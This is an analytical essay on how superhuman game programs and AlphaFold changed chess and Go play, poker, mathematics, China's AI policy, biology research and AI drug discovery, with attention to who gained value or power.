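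But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Programmers and mathematicians have put a huge number of worked examples online, and AI companies have a strong interest in automating programming because they employ so many programmers. Either could explain part of the pattern. General models also translate and write well, although essays can't be graded with a quick test. They learned this from human writing, which suggests that easy checking matters more for surpassing people than for matching them.

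The law is also hard to refute. In NOTA6's version, AI will eventually do every task that is both solvable and easy to check, so a defender can always say that a task AI fails at was not solvable. For example, anyone with a computer can instantly check the two prime factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, yet no AI can find the factors of a well-chosen number of that size. The fifth condition explains this failure better than "solvable" does, because a nearly correct factor earns no partial credit and so gives training nothing to build on.

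How easily a task can be checked seems to predict how well an AI does on ordinary cases, but it is a much weaker guide to how the AI will hold up against an opponent looking for weaknesses. Go is about as easy to check as any task, and KataGo's results in normal play were superb, but those games did not test the positions that such an opponent would look for. Similarly, a few clicks show that an app works, but checking that it is secure means covering every input an attacker might try.

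The law predicts that AI will succeed early at some tasks that confer power and progress slowly at others. An advertising system learns within seconds whether someone clicked, and a fast trader soon learns whether an order made money. Someone breaking into a computer system also knows at once whether it worked and can practise on a copy. But wars, elections and treaties each happen once, their results can take years to become clear, people disagree about what counts as success, and the other side adapts. If Wei is right, machines should become good at earning money in fast markets well before they become good at politics.

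People can, however, break a large task into smaller ones that are easier to check. A political campaign could test thousands of messages on small groups and measure which ones bring in donations, without an AI that can work out how to win an election. Its staff would still have to judge whether the messages that raise money also win votes.

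## What did superhuman game players change beyond the board?

DeepMind never sold AlphaZero or entered it in a public tournament. The programs that changed professional chess were the ones players could run at home, above all Stockfish, which is free. Their effect on human play is unusually easy to study because people have recorded the moves of important games for generations, and a strong program can now grade each move.

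### Who decides what a good move is

The commentators on the 2013 world chess championship worked without an engine because they wanted to offer "the human take", but any viewer running an engine at home could see at once when they were wrong. A year later broadcasters began to show a bar beside the board that displays which side is ahead in an engine's evaluation, and by how much, but not the engine's recommended move. Anicker studied the change in 271 hours of transcribed commentary on 11 leading tournaments between 2013 and 2024. Commentators now usually start from the bar, and they revise their judgments when it moves against them. They used phrases like "the engine says" 158 times, although engines rarely produce words. When they admired a move that the engine rated poorly, they tended to call it good "practically speaking".

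Anicker describes this as a transfer of authority. In any field, some people decide what counts as competent work, as critics and collectors do in art. In 1997 grandmasters shared this authority with computers because they still judged quiet positions better. They lost it after neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s. Players now rate a game's "accuracy" by how closely its moves match the engine's choices, and a blunder is a move that makes the engine's evaluation drop sharply.

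Experienced masters lost standing because anyone can now consult an engine, which is a better authority than their knowledge. Younger players gained, and in 2024 Gukesh Dommaraju became world champion at 18. Rival schools of chess thought have mostly disappeared. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence* describes how players in the 1990s and 2000s argued over a finished game while onlookers of any strength joined in, but an engine can now settle such an argument in a second.

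Presenters who are not strong players gained too, since they can rely on an engine for the expertise they lack. One contestant in the 2024 qualifying tournament for the world championship said he would not play if he couldn't make videos about his games. Chess.com began to run events with prize funds comparable to those of FIDE, the game's traditional governing body. Magnus Carlsen, who has close ties to Chess.com, gave up his FIDE world title without a match after FIDE refused to change the format. All 12 slow games of his 2018 title match had been draws. TechSpot reports that he cited a lack of motivation for giving up the title.

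Anicker's transcripts are strong evidence that commentators defer to engines. They can't show how much engines contributed to the growth of the chess audience, because online video spread over the same years, and the 2020 lockdowns and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many new players.

Chess engines have changed what every professional player studies, but this gives their makers little power. Stockfish's volunteer developers could not use it to favour a player or an opening, because anyone can check its evaluations with another engine. They also charge nothing for it, and the money goes instead to companies with an audience.

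### Did people play better?

Professional chess has become more accurate over time, at least as measured by Stockfish. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* summarises a 2020 study by Strittmatter and colleagues of 125 years of tournaments. The share of moves that match Stockfish's choice rises with players' year of birth, and it rises faster for those born after about 1980, who were still learning when strong programs reached home computers. They also had the internet and large databases of games, so engines may not be the only cause.

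Better preparation may also have led to more draws in slow chess. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first official version with a neural network and was about 130 Elo points stronger than the version before it. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), 36 of the 38 months from October 2020 had a higher share of draws than any month before the pandemic. The timing fits, but the pandemic also disrupted tournaments that year, so the engine's effect is hard to isolate.

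Some grandmasters now choose slightly inferior moves early in the game to avoid their opponents' memorised preparation. Anicker thinks this explains why Bilalić and colleagues found that elite play has become less precise in the past few years. Players often don't understand the engine moves they have memorised. One commentator in 2024 described the computer assistant as "far, far too strong for you". The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that an engine that started each game without one of its knights beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 at fast chess.

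The best evidence that people learned from a machine comes from Go. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, the Go program KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning after its own move and after the human's. The human move's quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 50% chance of winning and the human's gives 47%, the human's move scores 97.

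Average move quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Shin and colleagues also marked the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. Familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and these novel moves by about 1.11. Before superhuman AI, novel moves scored 0.61 points below familiar ones on average, and afterwards only 0.09 below. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply add up, an improvement of 0.6 points per move is worth about 18 percentage points against an opponent who has not improved.

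Shin and colleagues tested whether players had merely memorised the machine's moves by removing the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and in moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line. Memorisation can't explain all of these results. But the study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, a separate study by Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), also found that move quality rose.

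Watching AlphaGo win probably didn't make anyone better at Go by itself. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), professionals seem to have gained little from seeing an AI's moves, but they did benefit from seeing its reasoning. Players could see that reasoning once they had their own programs to query.

Some of the change also began before any program was superhuman. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured tension, or how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another. Tension in professional games stayed level from 1980 to 2007 and began to climb after 2008, when programs like Crazy Stone were improving but still far weaker than the top players. It peaked in 2016–19 and has stayed high since. Higher tension does not necessarily mean better play, and human error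 rates still rise as fights accumulate, while those of engines seem to stay low.

AlphaGo also changed how some players felt about the game. Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there would still be an opponent he could not defeat.

### Teaching grandmasters an AI's ideas

Engines show players which move to make but rarely why. DeepMind researchers tried to extract AlphaZero's reasons directly (Schut et al., 2025, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it rejected, and looked for patterns in its neural network that were consistently stronger along the preferred line. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

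They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether it chose better moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. Another filter kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's games expressed better than human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles that illustrated 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

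| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small pawn weakness, then gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop and continued developing its pieces. The grandmaster had made a natural developing move instead.

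Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange moves, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's play without the selected concepts. Even so, top experts seem able to learn something from a superhuman system if someone works hard to extract it.

### When people stopped helping chess engines

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which players do the planning and consult a computer during the game for calculation. Later "freestyle" events allowed any mixture of people and machines, and these teams became known as centaurs. In 2005, two American amateurs running three computers won one of these events against a field that included grandmasters using chess engines. They were better than their opponents at deciding which positions to examine and which program to trust.

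In 2014, a human-led team could still win a chess tournament that allowed computers. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes an online tournament in which 30 invited entrants, some from pure computer chess, could use any software and hardware. A team led by Anson Williams of England won by one point (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). This is weak evidence of human skill, because entrants chose their own machines and the margin was small.

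The human contribution to freestyle chess teams is also hard to measure. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan used the engine Rybka to grade the moves of freestyle teams and of engines playing alone. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he acknowledged that this could bias the results, because many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. He started again with Stockfish 4 as the judge.

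By 2017, Anicker writes, human intervention could only make an engine play worse. A former challenger for the world title said in 2024 that ten years earlier he would happily have used an ordinary laptop and his own knowledge to play against a supercomputer, but he now doubted that he could add anything even to a supercomputer's play. So human help stopped improving engine play sometime between about 2014 and 2017, nearly 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. The date is less clear for correspondence chess, where players have days to think. In *Talking modern correspondence chess*, ChessBase maintains that players and engines still research openings together, though it sells a database of correspondence games.

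People also lost the job of choosing between programs. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), this choice began to matter again once engines of very different designs became available, but a program now makes it.

Chess fits a wider pattern. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of many experiments, in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but no better than the stronger of the person and the AI working alone. It also cites Krakowski and colleagues, who found that ordinary chess ability predicted results less well once strong engines were involved, while skill at choosing and tuning engines mattered more.

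### Poker and the Pentagon

In January 2017 Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals at a casino in Pittsburgh. It finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, but the chips were not real money. The professionals shared a prize fund of $200,000.

Libratus first worked out a strategy by playing a simplified version of the game against itself. After each practice hand, it compared its result with what other choices would have won and made the better choices more likely next time. In two-player games, this method, called counterfactual regret minimisation, approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run. During the match, Libratus recalculated the later part of each hand in finer detail, and overnight it filled gaps in its strategy that its opponents'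 bets had exposed.

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player poker. It won about five big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hundred hands, over 10,000 hands. Its initial training took about 12,400 core-hours of computing, compared with roughly 15 million for Libratus. Facebook, which helped develop Pluribus, did not release the code because cheats could have used it.

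Poker professionals didn't need either program, because commercial "solvers", which apply related methods to a single hand, had been on sale since about 2015. A player enters the cards each side might hold and the allowed bet sizes, and the solver calculates how often each side should bet, call or fold. High-stakes professionals soon studied with solvers routinely. Since rivals could buy the same tools, much of the benefit went to those who studied hardest and to the companies that sold the software.

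People also make money by using poker programs on online poker sites, which ban outside help during play. Bloomberg reported in 2024 on a group from Siberia that had built a business around poker bots. A bot doesn't have to be superhuman to make money this way, since it only has to beat the people at its table.

Sandholm founded a company, Strategy Robot, to apply these methods to military problems, where each side also hides information and bluffs. *Wired* reported in January 2019 that the US Army had given the company a two-year contract worth up to $10 million, in support of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies. Even the full $10 million would be tiny next to a defence budget of about $700 billion. Neither the army nor the company appears to have published results showing whether the software improved planning or whether any unit adopted it.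 The contract shows that the Pentagon was interested in the methods, but it isn't evidence of military strength.

### Game methods in mathematics

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor applied AlphaZero's method to matrix multiplication, a calculation that computers constantly perform on grids of numbers. Its designers turned the search for a faster procedure into a single-player game in which fewer moves mean fewer multiplications. The school method needs 64 multiplications to multiply two 4-by-4 grids, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. AlphaTensor found a way with 47, but it works only in a special arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Within days the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer beat another of its records, for 5-by-5 grids, by one multiplication.

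DeepMind's AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's learning method with a language model. It trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean, a formal language for machine-checked proofs. In July 2024 AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later Google and OpenAI reported gold-medal scores from general language models that read the problems in English and kept to the contestants' time limit.

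DeepMind published its methods, so the link from games to these systems is well documented, but the systems' economic value is much less clear. AlphaProof also suggests that a specialised system's lead over general models can be short, though the general models' training may have used some of the same ideas. AlphaFold, DeepMind's most useful scientific system, is a weaker example of transfer because it did not learn by self-play.

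### What DeepMind gained

AlphaGo made DeepMind famous. The company says that more than 200 million people watched the Seoul match. The direct winnings were small, and DeepMind gave the $1 million prize to charity.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, two years before AlphaGo's match in Seoul, so AlphaGo can explain only part of DeepMind's funding. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018, and in 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off DeepMind's £1.1 billion debt. AlphaGo may have helped persuade Alphabet that such spending was worthwhile, and it probably helped DeepMind recruit, but no public record shows how much Alphabet would have spent without it.

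### Did AlphaGo prompt China's AI plan?

In July 2017 China's government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. When the plan came out, The New York Times reported that two professors who had advised the government on AI also described the victory over Lee Sedol as a Sputnik moment. Their account is better evidence that AlphaGo influenced the plan than the dates alone, because they were close to the decision.

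But China had begun to promote AI before the Seoul match. Internet Plus, a 2015 government programme, listed it as a priority. The plan's main technical themes, such as crowd intelligence and autonomous systems, closely match a proposal called "AI 2.0" by Pan Yunhe and others at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The White House published AI reports in October 2016, which gave Chinese officials another reason to act. AlphaGo probably made senior officials pay attention sooner and helped AI advocates win funding for plans they already had. There is only weak evidence that China would have had no such plan without AlphaGo.

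### Skill, publicity or method

If AlphaGo had narrowly lost to Lee Sedol and DeepMind had published the same research, AlphaTensor would have been just as feasible, and Go players would probably still have had superhuman programs within a year or two. Chinese officials would have had a less alarming story to tell, and DeepMind would have been less famous.

| Effect | Main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
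| Engines became the judges of chess moves | Skill, once anyone could run an engine | Strong |
| Professionals played better Go | Skill, once players had their own programs | Fairly strong, but without a comparison group |
| Poker professionals studied with solvers | Method, which spread before Libratus won | Strong for the spread, weaker for the gain to any one player |
| Sandholm's company won a defence contract | Method, probably helped by publicity | Strong for the contract, none for military results |
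| AlphaTensor and AlphaProof | Method | Strong for the link, weak for economic value |
| DeepMind's fame and funding | Publicity | Strong for fame, weak for funding |
| China's 2017 plan | Publicity | Moderate for its timing, weak for its existence |

Game programs' skill had its largest effects where people could run the programs themselves, which also stopped any one owner from keeping the benefit to itself. DeepMind gained most obviously from publicity, but it could not control who else reacted to that publicity. One of the strongest reactions may have come from a government that wanted to overtake the United States.

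## What has AlphaFold changed in biology and medicine, and for whom?

AlphaFold 2 spread through biology for much the same reason that Stockfish changed chess, which is that anyone could run it. In 2021 DeepMind began giving away the program and its predictions, and millions of researchers have since used them. The benefit to basic science is fairly easy to document. There is no good evidence yet that AlphaFold has brought a medicine to patients sooner. The company that Alphabet founded to design drugs with the technology has raised billions of dollars but apparently has not yet tested a drug in people.

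### What AlphaFold 2 predicts

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, called the protein's structure. This shape largely determines what the protein does, because other molecules have to fit against it. Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein and change how it works. The HIV drug saquinavir, for example, blocks an enzyme that the virus needs to copy itself.

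Biologists can read a protein's sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring its structure is slow. In the most common method, x-ray crystallography, they grow a crystal of the protein, fire x-rays at it and work out the structure from the resulting pattern. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) estimate that this can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more per protein. Laboratories have published structures for about 130,000 distinct proteins since the 1970s, less than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences biologists know. Even among human proteins, only 35% had any measured structure in 2021, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, and often that structure covered only a fragment of the protein.

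Simulating the folding exactly takes too much computing, and so does trying every possible shape, because even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. AlphaFold 2 relies on evidence from evolution instead. Its main input is the protein's sequence, together with related sequences from other organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to match. As *Starting at Go* explains, positions in contact therefore tend to vary together across species, even when they are far apart on the chain. One part of AlphaFold 2's neural network uses these patterns to identify amino acids that are probably close together, and a second part places them in space. The program feeds its answer back through the network three times to refine it. It outputs three-dimensional coordinates, with a score for each amino acid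 that estimates how accurate its position is.

### The 2020 contest

Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested programs that predict protein structures every two years. Its organisers give out the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, and teams have three weeks to send in predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

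The main score measures how many amino acids a team has put close to the right place. Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids, and a prediction puts 120 of them within 1 ångström (roughly the width of an atom) of their true positions, 160 within 2, 190 within 4 and all 200 within 8. The score is the average of those percentages (60, 80, 95 and 100), or about 84. The assessors treated a score of 90 as being as accurate as an experiment.

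Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 before 2018, when the first AlphaFold reached nearly 60. AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 at the 2020 contest, CASP14. The organisers also rank teams by how far they beat the average on each protein. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports totals on that ranking of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up.

Nobody could predict structures well by hand, so AlphaFold is best compared with laboratory experiments. Laboratories add about 25,000 structures a year to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive that AlphaFold was trained on. At that pace, they would need around 8,000 years to measure the 200 million proteins that DeepMind had predicted structures for by July 2022. In *AlphaFold*, a post for the program's fifth anniversary, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) give DeepMind's estimate of hundreds of millions of years, which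 presumably assumes one team measuring one protein at a time.

Experiments are still better than AlphaFold for some questions. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with measured ones, in which AlphaFold 2 badly misplaced roughly 10% of the amino acids it was most confident about. The model also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but many proteins change shape when they bind to a drug or to each other. Experimenters can measure a protein with the drug attached.

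### A free database

In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and, with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, a free database of 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the database covered nearly every known protein. Hassabis and colleagues count more than 3 million users in over 190 countries, including more than 1 million in low- and middle-income countries.

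By releasing the code, DeepMind gave up most of its control over who uses AlphaFold 2 and for what. It left viral proteins out of the database for safety reasons, but anyone with the code and enough computing power can predict many of their structures. It also can't cut off a competitor or start charging for predictions that people have already downloaded.

### Did biologists stop doing experiments?

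AlphaFold 2 does not seem to have replaced laboratory work on protein structures. Hill and Stein studied 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited between 2017 and early 2024, and found that the rate hardly changed after AlphaFold 2's release in July 2021, and may have risen slightly. Leading journals kept publishing these structures at about the same rate. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data that researchers had collected after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

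Hill and Stein found little sign that researchers had instead moved to proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts badly. The program's average confidence score for the proteins that laboratories chose fell by only one point, and scores typically vary by ten. Hill and Stein note that another economist, Jerry Qian, did find such a shift within narrow classes of protein.

A steady number of experiments doesn't prove that they are still worth their cost. Structural biologists have spent years learning to do them, and many have secure jobs, so they may carry on out of habit or preference. Hill and Stein raise this possibility, though they think the journals' continued interest counts against it.

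AlphaFold 2 has, however, changed how biologists do some of these experiments. Crystallographers usually interpret their x-ray data by starting from the known structure of a similar protein and adjusting it. Before 2021, this shortcut required a measured structure of a similar protein, but an AlphaFold prediction can now serve as the starting point. Among proteins with no measured relative, the share of crystal structures that used the shortcut rose 21 percentage points from just under half. By early 2024, when researchers used the shortcut on a protein without a close measured relative, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

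### More research on neglected proteins

Hill and Stein's main test compares two groups within a curated catalogue of about 547,000 proteins. When AlphaFold 2's predictions came out, 8% of these proteins already had a measured structure, so the predictions added little. The other 92% had no structure and gained a fairly good one almost immediately. If a lack of structures had been holding research back, work on the second group should have grown faster than work on the first.

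Hill and Stein counted papers about each protein from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers on structure itself. The proteins with measured structures started with about nine times as many papers each, so comparing growth in absolute numbers would have made little sense. They compared percentage growth, using this formula for the expected number of papers on a protein in a year:

papers = exp(α + λ·Unsolved + τ·Post + κ·Unsolved·Post)

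"Unsolved" is 1 for a protein without a measured structure and 0 otherwise, and "Post" is 1 from 2022 onwards. κ measures how much the unsolved group gained relative to the solved one. When κ is 0.150, the relative gain is e^0.150 − 1, or 16%.

The gain is relative, since the number of papers in the catalogue fell for both groups, probably because curators take years to add new ones. For every 100 papers a year in each group before 2022, the catalogue lists about 61 a year afterwards for solved proteins and about 71 for unsolved ones, which is 16% more. The comparison therefore assumes that curators fell behind equally on both groups.

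| What Hill and Stein counted | Gain for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 16% | 14% to 19% |
| Papers, divided among the proteins each one covers | 22% | 19% to 26% |
| Papers about one protein only | 25% | 21% to 30% |
| Tests of possible drug molecules | 2% | −22% to +34% |

The ranges follow from the standard errors in the paper. The gain in papers also grew over time, reaching 35 to 40% in 2024.

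AlphaFold 2 probably caused much of this growth. Research on solved and unsolved proteins followed similar trends before 2021, and by 2024 papers about unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold publications about 50% more often than papers about solved ones. Hill and Stein also compared very short proteins, which DeepMind left out of the database, with slightly longer ones that it included. Research on the longer ones grew faster, but the estimated increase for 2024 ranges from twofold to 200-fold, so it supports only the direction of the effect. The study is a working paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed.

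AlphaFold helped the biochemist Andrea Pauli's group work out how Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs that they already knew was essential for fertilisation, recognises sperm. It predicted the structure of a little-known sperm protein, and the group guessed that this protein joined two others to form a complex that attaches to Bouncer. They confirmed this with experiments and published the result in *Cell* in 2024.

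### No detected rise in early drug work

The last row of the table covers one of the first steps in finding a drug, testing whether small molecules stick to a chosen protein. Hill and Stein took data on these tests from ChEMBL, a public database, and found no significant change.

The 95% range includes a fall of 22% and a rise of 34%, so drug work could have grown as much as basic research did without the study detecting it. ChEMBL also lacks the many tests that drug companies keep private. The result rules out a very large increase in published tests, but not a smaller, useful one.

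Hill and Stein suggest that a lack of basic biological research may be holding back drug development. Before a company spends money testing molecules against a protein, it wants evidence that the protein matters in a disease, and biologists know little about most of the proteins that gained structures in 2021. It seems less likely that the explanation is that laboratories had already measured the structures of nearly all the proteins worth targeting, because a programme at the US National Institutes of Health estimates that drugs could target as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those.

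### A study of AlphaFold's users

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) reached a more favourable result in *AI in Science*, a report from the Innovation Growth Lab. They compared researchers whose work builds on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists. The AlphaFold group submitted measured structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate, and their structures tended to be less like known ones, but they published only 2.5% more papers. Papers that cite AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in a clinical article, but researchers in the AlphaFold group had no significant increase in such citations.

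Google DeepMind funded the study. The lab that ran it discloses this on its page for *AI in Science* and says it kept full control of the method, analysis and report. In its anniversary post, DeepMind calls the study independent without mentioning the funding. The post also combines two results into a claim that "novel" structures increased by over 40%, although the 45 to 49% figure covers all submissions.

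The studies disagree less than they seem to, because Hill and Stein measured the whole field while Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared AlphaFold users with non-users. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each deposit ten structures a year, and 100 of them adopt AlphaFold and deposit 45% more. The total rises 4.5%, from 10,000 to 10,450, which would be hard to see in a chart of all deposits.

The users might also have pulled ahead without AlphaFold. Ambitious, well-funded laboratories tend to adopt new tools early, and they would probably have measured more structures anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar earlier careers to reduce this problem, but they concede that they can't rule it out. Hill and Stein's count of all deposits avoids this problem, but nobody knows how many structures the field would have produced without AlphaFold. The 45 to 49% probably overstates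 AlphaFold's effect, and it doesn't show whether the field as a whole sped up.

### Why a solved step barely speeds up a drug

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop and finding the protein's structure takes 5% of that, about seven months. A program that removes this step entirely cuts the total to 11.4 years, so development goes about 5% faster (12 divided by 11.4 is 1.053). In general, if a step takes a share p of the time and a tool makes it s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

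1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 0.05, a tool that works ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.047, and an infinitely fast one by a factor of 1.053. The infinitely fast tool saves about three weeks more. Once a program is good enough, further gains in skill at the same task add very little.

The 5% is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that developers could have done the step without AlphaFold, just more slowly, which isn't always true. Pauli's group would have had to wait, perhaps indefinitely, for someone else to measure the sperm protein. In such cases a prediction makes a project possible, which is worth far more than saving a few months. Hill and Stein's results suggest that this happens regularly in basic research, but that drug developers usually lack other things they need as well.

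Hill told Kellogg Insight, in *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026), that drug discovery has so many bottlenecks that there is "no single task that you could fully automate" to speed it up meaningfully. The largest bottleneck may be choosing the right protein to target. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, a November 2026 column from the Wall Street Journal, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock, an image it borrows from Daphne Koller, who founded the drug company Insitro. AlphaFold helps people design drugs that fit their targets. Most drugs that fail in trials already fit well, but their targets turn out not to control the disease.

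According to the same column, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, expects AI to cut average development time from 12 years to about eight within a decade. Finding protein structures faster could not by itself cut the time by a third. He also hopes that 12% of drugs entering human trials will win approval, up from 8% now. That would produce 50% more approved drugs from the same number of trials, and it depends mostly on picking better targets and safer molecules.

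### Following the money to Isomorphic Labs

Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AI, and Hassabis runs both it and DeepMind. In January 2024 the company announced its first two partnerships. Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and Novartis $37.5 million, with up to about $2.9 billion more between them if the projects reached agreed milestones. Johnson & Johnson and Merck have since signed deals.

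Under the deal with Merck (MSD outside North America) that Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 19 November, Isomorphic designs molecules against one cancer target. Merck tests them in the laboratory and in patients, then makes and sells any resulting drug. Isomorphic receives an upfront payment, milestone payments and a percentage of sales. It can also pay part of the development costs in return for a larger percentage.

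Isomorphic Labs has raised far more from investors than its first partners guaranteed to pay it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) lists rounds of $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026, a total of $7.7 billion. Lilly and Novartis's upfront payments come to about 1% of that. The two 2026 rounds were the year's largest in biotechnology, according to *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026), and the second came during a fall in technology shares. Isomorphic has declined to disclose its valuation, but the Journal's column cites a reported $50 billion, more than the value of several established drugmakers with billions of dollars in annual sales.

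Isomorphic Labs' first human trial keeps moving back. In January 2025 Hassabis said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year, and in January 2026 he expected the first trials by the end of 2026. When the company announced the $5 billion round on 17 November, it was still working "towards clinical trials". No report of a first dose had appeared by early December 2026, so the company has probably not yet given a drug to anyone. A year's delay is common in drug development and doesn't show that the molecules are bad.

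There is also little public evidence that Isomorphic Labs' drug candidates are good. The company mentions positive laboratory results in cancer and immune disease but has not published them, as the Israeli newspaper Globes notes in *חברת התרופות הסודית של אלפאבית בגיוס חסר תקדים*. In February 2026 Isomorphic claimed that its private drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how small molecules fit proteins. The company ran that comparison itself, and relatively few drugs fail because they fit their target protein poorly.

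### Who has gained, and has anyone gained power?

Biologists are the clearest beneficiaries, especially those who study proteins whose structures nobody had measured and those who could never have afforded to measure one. They paid nothing for AlphaFold 2, so DeepMind captured almost none of this value directly.

AlphaFold brought DeepMind prestige. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and the prize has surely helped Isomorphic raise money. Alphabet's stake in Isomorphic could be worth many billions of dollars at the reported valuation. But that valuation is based on what investors expect future AI-designed drugs to earn, so it is weak evidence of what AlphaFold's skill has earned so far.

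Neither gain gives Alphabet much power over medicine. Drug companies can use the free predictions or other design software, and they control the trials, factories and sales that turn a molecule into income. The software firm Schrödinger, which has helped drugmakers design molecules for decades, is worth less than $2 billion. DeepMind kept tighter control of AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, by limiting its online server to non-commercial use. But rivals soon built their own versions.

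Isomorphic is now using some of its new funding to build its own clinical operation. If one of its drugs succeeds, a patent would let the company block copies for years and charge more for the drug. That would give it market power over the patients and health services that need the drug, much as any successful drug company has. This power would depend on trials and patent law as much as on AI.

### The optimists' reply

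People who expect AlphaFold to transform medicine can fairly say that it is too early to look for new drugs, since development normally takes 10 to 15 years. Even saquinavir, which regulators hurried through during the AIDS epidemic, was approved in 1995, six years after researchers published the structure of its target. At the normal pace, a drug project that began with the predictions of July 2021 would finish between 2031 and 2036. Hill and Stein agree that approved drugs could not have appeared yet, so they looked at early tests instead.

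Optimists can also point to basic research on disease. By 2024, the number of papers linking proteins to diseases had grown by at least 60% more for the newly covered proteins than for the others. If the delay comes from gaps in biological knowledge, as Hill and Stein suspect, such papers should appear first and drug projects should follow.

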